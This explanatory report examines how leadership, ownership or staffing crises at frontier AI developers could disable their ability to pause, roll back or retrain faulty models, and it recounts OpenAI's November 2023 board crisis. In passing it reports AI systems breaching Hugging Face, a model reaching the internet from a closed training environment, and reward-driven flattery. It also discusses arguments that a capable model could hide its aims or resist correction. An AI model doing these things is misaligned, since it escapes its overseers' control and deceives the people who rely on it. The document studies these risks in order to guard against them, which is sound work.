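# Governance crises at frontier AI developers and the ability to pause, roll back or retrain a model

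## What it takes to correct a frontier AI model

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. If a model turns out to have a fault, during training or after release, the developer has to correct it. The developer can pause the work, restore an earlier version or retrain the model. *Correction capacity* is a developer's ability and willingness to do this in time to prevent harm.

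A developer's ability to correct a model depends partly on engineering and partly on who runs, owns and funds the company, which can change very quickly. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back four days later. Whether such an upheaval could leave a developer unable or unwilling to correct a dangerous model depends partly on what a correction involves.

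A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Developers first train a base model on a huge body of text. OpenAI then fine-tunes its base model on good answers written by people or other models, and finishes with reinforcement learning, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can return to an earlier state.

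### Pausing, rolling back and retraining

Pausing means stopping a training run, an evaluation, or the internal or public use of a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a pause that August. The company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It did so because OpenAI models had recently breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and because early tests suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks.

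A pause needs staff who know which jobs are running and can stop each of them, and a recent checkpoint so that work can resume without starting over. It also needs money. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays". A pause may also cover only part of the work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its published set of rules on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. In it, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the top danger level until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people can interrupt AI systems, points out that development continued. Only some work had stopped, so whether a pause prevents harm depends on what it covers.

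Rolling back a model means replacing it, whether in use or in training, with an earlier saved version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. An update released on 24 and 25 April had made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. By Sunday 27 April the company had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

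That was quick, partly because OpenAI had kept the old version in working order and controlled access to ChatGPT, so users did not have to do anything. Business customers are harder to move. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how developers could restrict or withdraw a model after release, warns that a shutdown may break software built on the model, drive customers to competitors, and in some industries lead to deaths. It advises developers to prepare by keeping control of access, setting up a dedicated response team, writing the right to withdraw a model into customers' contracts, and arranging fallback systems. Its two examples of fast withdrawals, Microsoft's chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta's Galactica after three days, had not been available long enough for many customers to depend on them. None of these measures helps once a developer has published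 a model's weights, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people hold.

Retraining means discarding a faulty model, or part of its training, and training again with changes. Rolling back GPT-4o removed the flattery, but the cause lay in the training. OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was revising how it collects and uses feedback. Finding such a fault takes people who know how the model was trained, including what changed recently and why.

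The time and money needed to retrain a model depend on which stage of training introduced the fault. If it arose in the last stage, the developer can start again from the base model, but correcting a fault in the base model itself takes months of work and a very large sum for computing power. Sometimes a developer abandons the model instead. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that OpenAI would not resume training a model that had reached the public internet from a closed training environment.

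Developers often use these options one after another. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built for long tasks, that failed in ways the existing tests had missed. The company paused staff access, built new tests from the failures, and then worked on the model's alignment, or how closely its behavior matches what its developers intend.

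### The five parts of correction capacity

A frontier AI model can be corrected only if someone notices the fault (detection), someone has the power to order a response (formal authority) and is willing to use it (will), and the staff can carry out the order (technical means), all before the harm is done (time).

OpenAI at first failed to detect GPT-4o's flattery. The standard tests looked good, and none of the tests it ran before release measured flattery. Detection can also fail when people already have the evidence. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Detection therefore requires both alarms and experienced people with the time to work out what an odd signal means.

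Formal authority is the legal or written power to give an order, whether or not others would obey it. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Many developers' frameworks are vaguer. Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed those of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They found that most use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it is unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto.

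A person with the authority to correct a model may still not do so. O'Brien and colleagues list the reasons: damage to the company's reputation, lost revenue, legal exposure, and the fear that a less careful competitor will pull ahead. Before the GPT-4o update was released, a few expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI could have held the update back but released it because the users who tried it liked it, a decision it later called wrong. Managers gave good numbers more weight than a vague warning, without anyone defying an order to stop. This is probably the usual way that people with authority fail to use it.

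Technical means are the tools and skills that put an order into effect. In the case that Stan reported, an alert went off on 20 September 2026, about 12 minutes after the model first got a query out to the internet, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff shut it down manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert. In November OpenAI described a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That figure excludes the time before the decision, which engineering does not shorten.

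The time available limits the other four parts. A model that flatters people does its damage over days and weeks, so staff have time to meet, but a model that can attack computer systems may leave them very little time. Under rules OpenAI described in August 2026, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity.

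A correction needs every part, so strength in one cannot make up for the lack of another. Even a perfect shutdown mechanism is useless if the company's leaders will not use it, and a determined board can do little about a fault that nobody has found.

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish two kinds of control, and the distinction cuts across this list. *Technical control* concerns whether anyone can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. *Institutional control* concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. Institutional control depends on technical control, since nobody can usefully order a stop that the staff cannot carry out. But technical control alone gives little protection. Their example is a draft code of conduct from Microsoft AI, which forbids the company's models to resist correction or shutdown. They think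 this is the right rule for a machine, but point out that it doesn't specify who controls the shutdown mechanism or who decides to use it.

The paper makes a proposal but does not test it, and three of its four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the institutional side. Its distinction between technical and institutional control is still useful. In September 2026, a person knew of the problem within 15 minutes but the automatic stop failed, which was a lapse in technical control. A change of leadership would instead damage institutional control. New owners may change who is allowed to order a rollback, or how much weight a warning carries, even though they do not delete the checkpoints. If enough engineers leave over such changes, technical control suffers as well.

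### Why a missed correction could be final

Some researchers argue that developers of advanced AI may not be able to learn from failure the way most engineers do. A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. While it is weak, people notice and correct it. A sufficiently capable one could hide its aims or act to prevent its correction, and if it succeeded, nobody would get to apply the lesson. On this view, developers' methods must work the first time they build a model that capable, although they will have tried those methods only on weaker models.

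Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing proponent of this argument, calls that occasion the "first critical try". *AGI Ruin* compares it with the early history of neural networks, when researchers worked for decades with a fragile component before they found a simple one that performed much better. Simple, robust methods for alignment may also exist, but we would have to manage without them if nobody had discovered them in time. Another essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, describes a Mars probe that flew for 330 days and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The likely cause was a leaking valve, which would have been a small fault on a workbench but was fatal in space because no engineer could reach it.

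*On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) examines what the phrase means and how much of this is true. The answer depends largely on what counts as a try. If developers release many models of slowly rising ability, and catch the misaligned ones while they are still weak, they get many tries before the dangerous one. The reply is that a method can work on every model too weak to defeat it and then fail on the next. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

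Nobody has settled these questions since. That may not matter much here, because correction is important on either view. If there is one last chance, developers have to make every correction before it. If they can learn as they go, they learn only by stopping to fix the faults they find in weaker models, and a company that sees a fault and carries on gains nothing from having many tries.

Safety plans include several measures meant to keep correction possible. One is to build corrigible models, which accept correction and shutdown instead of resisting them. Another is to raise capability in small steps and check the model after each one. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* asked developers to set risk thresholds beforehand and to be ready to pause if the matching safeguards were missing. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*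 proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Developers can also release models only in ways they can later undo, as O'Brien and colleagues envisioned.

Corrigible models, proceeding in small steps and reversible releases all depend on a developer that is able and willing to act. Someone has to order the shutdown, heed the warnings that small steps produce, or reverse the release. These measures also require early preparation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that humanity should build the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure for a worldwide halt before it needs one. The same applies to a single company, which cannot negotiate a fallback contract or build and test a stop system in the middle of an emergency.

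### Who decides, and what counts as a governance crisis

The chief executive usually has the most direct say over a model. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, and at OpenAI and Anthropic another body has power over the board. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints and removes every director of OpenAI's commercial company. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

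Investors provide the money and often hold votes. Cloud suppliers provide the computers, usually under long contracts. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, and such commitments make idle machines expensive. The developer also may not control every data centre that runs its models. Safety teams do much of the testing and monitoring, and without them the developer's leaders may never learn that they have a decision to make.

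A governance crisis is a sudden change in, or open conflict over, who runs, owns or finances a developer, or the loss of many of its safety staff at once. A planned succession does not count, nor does a faulty model by itself.

Some crises last only a few days or weeks, during which nobody can be sure whose orders stand. Even four days is much longer than the half hour that OpenAI allows for a top-priority alert. But the company expects the staff who handle such alerts to pause a job themselves, so a brief leadership fight might delay only the stops expensive enough to need senior approval. A short disruption also does harm only if a model needs correcting while it lasts.

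A crisis can instead cause a lasting shift in priorities. The new leadership is secure, staff follow its orders and the stop systems work, but leaders now need far more evidence before they will use those systems. Outsiders may struggle to see this shift. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their safety commitments in later versions of their frameworks without clear justification. If a company does not publish its changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a revision is sensible or a retreat from its commitments.

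## How one crisis can disable several correction options at once

A developer that can pause, roll back and retrain a model can use each option as a backup for the others. If retraining would take too long, staff can restore an earlier version, and if every earlier version has the same fault, they can switch the model off. This redundancy protects the developer only to the extent that the options fail for different reasons, and all three depend on many of the same people and the same money.

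### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is one event that disables several safeguards people had counted as separate. Zio (2025), in lecture slides on risk analysis, gives the example of the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear power plant in Alabama. A worker was using a candle to look for air leaks, and the flame spread. It burned cables that served several safety systems, including emergency cooling, so having several systems was little help.

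Zio separates common-cause failures from cascading ones, in which several components share a load and the failure of one puts more strain on the rest. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States spread this way. A governance crisis could cause either kind of failure. A new chief executive who refuses to stop any model is a common cause. A wave of resignations might instead start a cascade, because the remaining staff would have more alerts to investigate, would miss more of them, and might leave too.

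Jones (2025) argues in the NASA conference paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* that redundancy cannot reduce the risk of total failure below the risk of a common cause, meaning a single event that disables every backup. Common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures, but they are usually responsible when a system with many backups fails completely, because separate faults rarely disable every backup at once.

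In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply this reasoning to techniques for aligning models. They imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten gives no more protection than using one.

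Dung and Mai then compared seven real techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The techniques that fit easily into current training methods shared almost all their weaknesses. Two techniques with a higher "safety tax", meaning the money or performance given up to make a system safe, avoided many of these weaknesses but could fail if developers were unwilling or unable to accept that tax. Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory, and it concerns training techniques, not company politics. Still, new owners could quickly make a company less willing to pay for safety, and pausing, rolling back and retraining a model all cost money.

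### What pausing, rolling back and retraining have in common

The same few executives usually make the final decision on any expensive correction. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving in July 2026 as the company merged its safety and research work under a new vice-president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also reported that one executive would take charge of both sets of teams. This could make corrections faster, because the person who hears a warning can also order a change in training. But that person's poor judgement or sudden departure would affect both the staff who raise warnings and the staff who have to stop work.

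The options also depend on the same specialists. OpenAI sends its top-priority alerts to its safety, security and research teams, and relies on those teams to carry out the pause. People from those teams would probably also have to work out which checkpoint predates the fault and what to change when training restarts. A developer that kept every checkpoint could still be unable to roll back safely if the people who knew which one was sound had left.

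Pausing, rolling back and retraining a model all cost money, and so does monitoring it for faults. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model activity it covers. An owner who wanted to save money might cut monitoring first. Staff would then learn of faults later or not at all, which would weaken all three options even though no one had decided against using them.

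The correction options do not all depend on the same things, however. Staff on call can pause a single job without asking the chief executive. Restoring an old version of a public product depends mostly on whether engineers have kept it in working order. Retraining a base model takes months of funding, so a shortage of money would probably disrupt it first. How dangerous a crisis is depends heavily on how much the options' requirements overlap.

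### Illustrative probabilities

All the inputs in these calculations are invented for illustration. An option "fails" if the company does not carry it out in time, for any reason.

Suppose that pausing, rolling back and retraining a model each fail 10% of the time, that the failures are independent, and that any one of the three would be enough to prevent harm. All three would then fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

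If there is also a 5% chance that the company is in a crisis that disables all three options, the chance that every option fails rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is about fifty times higher. Nearly all of that comes from the crisis, so making the individual options more reliable hardly helps. If each failed 5% of the time instead of 10%, the total would fall only to 5.0%. Halving the chance of a crisis would reduce it to about 2.6%. Adding a fourth option that also failed 10% of the time, but that the crisis could not disable, would reduce it to about 0.5%. This is why Jones advises engineers to use components of different kinds and to avoid shared control, power or location.

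A crisis may weaken the options without disabling them. If it raises each one's failure rate to 50%, all three fail in 0.5³, or 12.5%, of crises. The overall chance that all three fail is then 0.05 × 0.125 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.7%. This assumes that the options still fail independently during a crisis. If instead one chief executive makes a single decision covering all three and refuses half the time, the overall chance is about 2.6%, more than three times as high, even though each option taken alone is about as unreliable as before.

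Engineers often use a shortcut called the beta-factor model, which dates from the 1970s. It needs only two numbers. Q is the total probability that any one option fails, and β (beta) is the fraction of those failures that come from a cause which disables every option. An option therefore fails through the common cause with probability βQ, and for reasons of its own with probability (1−β)Q. With three options, the probability that all of them fail is approximately:

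βQ + ((1−β)Q)³

The formula is approximate because it double-counts the rare cases in which the common cause occurs and all three options would have failed anyway.

If each option has a 10% chance of failing (Q) and one failure in ten has a shared cause (β = 0.1, in line with Jones's figure), the chance that all three fail is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1%. That is roughly eleven times the chance if the options failed independently. The chance would be 1.8% with two options and 1.0% with four. Adding more options would never bring it below 1%, which fits Jones's observation that more than two or three identical units usually add little.

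Jones's figure of one in ten is for engineered systems. The share of failures with a common cause, β, could well be higher in a company where the same executives must approve every major correction. If β were one half, the formula would give 5.0%.

### When a crisis coincides with a fault

The chance that a crisis coincides with a need for correction depends on how common crises are and how long they last. Suppose that a developer has a crisis every two years on average, and that each one impairs the company for 60 days. Crises then take up an average of 30 days a year, so a need for correction that arises at random has about an 8% chance of falling during one. To reach the 5% in the earlier example, roughly six in ten of these crises would have to disable all three options.

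The 60-day figure could easily be wrong. Altman was back at OpenAI within days in 2023, but questions about the episode persisted for months, according to Fortune (2025). The overlap drops below 1% if a crisis impairs a company for only five days, and rises above 20% if the impairment lasts six months. Which duration is closer depends on whether lingering distrust makes people slower to order a stop or only makes work less pleasant.

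A crisis is more likely to disrupt a slow correction than a fast one. Staff can finish a pause before a crisis begins, but retraining takes long enough that a crisis can interrupt it. If retraining takes 90 days and a crisis lasts 60, the two will overlap whenever the crisis starts during retraining or in the 60 days before it. At a rate of 0.5 crises a year, about one retraining run in five would overlap with a crisis.

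There are good reasons to think that faults and crises are related, although we have treated them as unrelated in the arithmetic so far. A serious incident can set off a leadership fight, because it forces people to decide whether to accept a very expensive delay and gives them something to blame one another for. A fight can also hide an incident, because senior people are busy, those who would have spotted the problem may have resigned, and a manager may withhold bad news that a rival could use. In that case the company's records would show few incidents during crises, and anyone who relied on them would underestimate how often the two coincide.

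Faults and crises may also share a cause. David Robinson, who worked on OpenAI's safety reports for 12 launches, resigned and published an essay about it on 3 October 2026. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports his argument that the company rushed from launch to launch and left too little room for care. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error". If Robinson is right, the hurry that lets faults through also drives away people who would help to correct them. His essay appeared less than two weeks after the September alert, when a training run failed to stop automatically. This is consistent with a shared cause, although the timing may be a coincidence and one resignation is not a governance crisis.

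If a model is three times as likely to need correction on a crisis day as on any other day, about 21% of needs for correction will arise during a crisis, compared with 8% if the two were unrelated.

### How far to trust these figures

Nobody has measured any of these inputs for AI developers. Analysts in the nuclear industry estimate common-cause failures from databases of past breakdowns, and an international standard for safety equipment lets engineers estimate β from a checklist about a system's design and operation. No comparable record exists of how often AI developers tried to correct a model and failed, or why. There are few such companies, and they rarely publish near misses. It can even be hard to establish whether an event happened, and so whether to count it as a crisis. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks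 from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The assumption that any one option is enough may also be wrong. Developers often use the options one after another, and if a correction needs all three, it fails when any one of them does. If each option independently fails 10% of the time, the correction fails 27% of the time without a crisis. Adding the 5% chance of a crisis that disables everything raises this only to 31%, so a company in that position should address ordinary failures before governance crises. The crisis is the main risk only where the options are backups for one another, as they may be in the first hours of an emergency, when either a pause or a rollback would stop the harm.

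A crisis could even make a company more ready to stop. New leaders may want to show that they take safety seriously, and staff who are unsure whose orders to follow may prefer to delay a launch. Journalists and regulators also pay closer attention. OpenAI's training pause of August 2026 came only weeks after the reports of Heidecke's departure, and the company also moved resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The reorganisation may have affected the company's readiness to stop, but it did not prevent this pause. However, the breach of Hugging Face had given OpenAI's leaders an obvious reason to act, and a fault that only a few specialists had noticed would have put much less pressure on them.

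Crises that make correction easier do not offset those that make it harder, at least when the options are backups for one another. In the example, all three options fail together 0.1% of the time without a crisis, so a crisis that guaranteed a correction could reduce the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. If half of all crises guaranteed a correction and the other half made one impossible, the total risk of all three failing would still be about 2.6%.

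## The November 2023 dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday it had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board. Any lesson about pausing a model is an inference, because no OpenAI model had misbehaved and nobody was trying to stop one. The episode is still the clearest case of a developer's board using its strongest legal power and failing to uphold its decision. Much of the detail comes from sworn testimony in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026.

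### The board's power and its complaint

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and restructured in 2019 to raise capital. The non-profit's board still controlled the whole organisation, including the commercial company that built the models. Its bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. The independent directors, who did not work at the company, held no shares in it (OpenAI, 2023). This was meant to let the board put the non-profit's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, ahead of profit. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

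The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. Brockman was the company's president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. If Sutskever sided with the independent directors, they had four of the six votes.

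Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a record of sworn pretrial testimony he gave in October 2025. He did not think it feasible until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The independent directors then asked him for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email, only to the three independent directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard of them.

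In its announcement, the board gave one reason for the dismissal, that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which had hindered their ability to do their job. The directors offered no examples until Toner gave some in public six months later. Fortune (2024) reported her claim that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and sometimes lied to it. She said the directors had not known that OpenAI was about to launch ChatGPT in November 2022, and learned of it on Twitter. Toner also said that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

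McCauley made much the same complaint at the trial. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that she told the court the board's role was to oversee the commercial company, and that the directors could not trust the information they were given for that purpose. She also accused Altman of lying to another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner off the board.

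These complaints bear on the ability to correct a model, even though no faulty model prompted them, because they concern the directors' ability to supervise the company. A board cannot delay a release if it learns about it on social media. ChatGPT's launch was not an emergency, but the directors would have been equally unaware of a release that needed to be stopped. Directors who meet a few times a year rely on the chief executive for most of what they know about a model. If they come to distrust that person, they may have no other way to find out whether a model needs correcting.

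### From the dismissal to the return

The directors told Altman around midday on Friday, a few minutes before the decision took effect. They made Murati interim chief executive and said they expected a "seamless transition". They also removed Brockman as chairman but announced that he would stay at the company. He resigned within hours, and so did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

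Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning either. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the board should have contacted Microsoft beforehand and that he could not get a clear explanation from the directors afterwards. He called the handling of the dismissal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. The American Bazaar reported from the same testimony that Microsoft first wanted to know whether there had been fraud, a security problem or other serious misconduct.

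By Saturday, investors were pressing for Altman's return and the board was discussing it. The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign, then let a deadline pass. They also held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies. Microsoft was preparing to take in OpenAI's staff. Its lawyers had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to file them on Monday morning, according to messages described in Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*.

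On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. According to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, Murati, whose screenshots had helped make the case against Altman, was working to bring him back. The board replaced her that day with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. At least two other people had reportedly turned the job down. Dozens of employees said they were resigning.

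On Monday, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team, and OpenAI's staff began circulating an open letter to the board. The signatories wrote that they might resign and join Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and Altman and Brockman returned. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. They also objected that the directors had replaced Murati within two days of appointing her, according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. Over 500 people had signed by the time that article appeared. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, or 97% of the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other counts differ slightly, and the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee, as The Philadelphia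 Inquirer (2023) noted. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal, which left three directors still refusing the letter's demands.

The directors gave way on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers. The outgoing directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at that point, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

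At the time of the dismissal, the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a large purchase of OpenAI shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. The dismissal put the deal at risk, but it went ahead after Altman came back.

### How the exit threat worked

An *exit threat* is a credible threat by staff, investors or suppliers to leave unless a decision is reversed. It does not take away a board's legal power. OpenAI's directors could lawfully have kept Altman out for good, but they would have had very little company left to govern. The dispute can be set out as a short decision tree:

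1. The board dismisses the chief executive. If the staff accept this, the decision stands.
2. If the staff object but cannot agree to leave together, the board faces scattered resignations. It can wait, and hire replacements.
3. If they can leave together, but only for a company without the computing power or the rights to continue their work, leaving means starting again. Many will probably stay.
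4. If the company they would join has both, the board must either reverse its decision or keep an empty company.

Microsoft's offer brought OpenAI's board to the last step in about three days. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. In return, he had wanted access to the intellectual property the partnership produced. Microsoft therefore had computers suited to the work and some rights to the technology. Other companies also tried to recruit OpenAI's researchers. Salesforce offered to match their pay and shares, as Fortune (2023) reported, but it could not let them keep working on the same models.

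Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's team and matching their pay and shares would cost roughly $25 billion. This was nearly twice what it had invested in OpenAI, and over $30 million for each of the 770 employees. Nadella's offer was partly defensive. He worried that staff would leave en masse, and he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's company, xAI. The offer also gave the team enormous leverage over OpenAI's board. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported at the time that Microsoft would not oppose Altman's return.

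Microsoft did all this with no formal power over OpenAI's board. When a lawyer asked Nadella what Microsoft could do if the board ignored its suggestions for new directors, he answered, "None." Microsoft still took part in discussions about who should join. Its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, objected strongly to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, in a text thread that included Nadella and Altman, according to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. Nadella testified that Altman and other insiders had asked for his views. None of the 13 or 14 people Microsoft suggested joined the board at first, but one did in March 2024. Microsoft influenced the outcome mostly through the jobs it offered, and much less through its opinions about directors.

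The staff's threat depended on their acting together, because 700 people who resign at once can take most of the company's knowledge with them. An open letter helps with this, because each new signature makes it safer for the next person to sign. But the signatories wrote only that they "may" resign, and Toner has said that many employees feared retaliation if they failed to support Altman, so the count of 747 probably overstates how many would have left.

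Employees who hoped to sell their shares in the share sale, at an $86 billion valuation, had a strong reason to want the company restored and much less reason to leave it. Microsoft's promise to match their shares would have reduced what they lost by leaving, but nobody knows how many would have trusted it, and the directors didn't know when they made their decision. If only a third of the signatories had left, OpenAI would have lost about 250 people, whom the board could not have replaced quickly.

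The board could make its own threat, to let the company fail. In a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that it could be consistent with the mission. Staff quoted her remark in their letter as proof that the board was unfit. The remark makes sense in principle, since a non-profit founded to make AI beneficial might do better to close a company than to run a dangerous one. It was also the only position from which the directors could resist a threat by staff to leave, because a board that will never accept an empty company has to give in to anyone who can credibly threaten to empty it.

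The directors needed to stay united to hold that position, but they did not. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying OpenAI would serve its mission, but that November 2023 was definitely not one of them. The directors also needed someone to run the company. A merger with Anthropic might have supplied new leaders and some staff, but the talks ended almost immediately because of practical obstacles that Sutskever could not recall.

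### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of its findings.

WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down. The decision was not driven by concerns about the safety or security of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work, its finances or what it had told investors and customers. The firm judged that the board's public statement accurately described its reasons. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

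WilmerHale was more critical of how the board carried out the dismissal. It found that the board had acted on a shortened timetable, without telling important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The board had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. In November 2023 the board had described its decision as the result of a "deliberative review process", which is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's account.

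The new board then said it had full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors. OpenAI also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

This review is the best evidence against the theory, widely circulated in the press, that the crisis was a hidden fight over a dangerous model. It has two weaknesses. The committee that commissioned it belonged to a board that existed because of Altman's return, though Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. OpenAI also published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions against the documents.

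The finding about product safety means that no particular safety problem drove the decision, but the directors' concerns could still have involved safety. Toner's complaint about safety processes was about honesty, but a board that receives false information about those processes cannot supervise safety. In his memo, Sutskever similarly accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's opinion of the DSB, OpenAI's internal board for reviewing releases, in a dispute involving the model GPT-4 Turbo.

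### What witnesses said under oath

The 2026 trial did little to change the account of why the board acted. Toner testified that there had been no single cause, and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was at times deceptive, Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reported. Altman denied trying to deceive the board. He spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the directors had removed him, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

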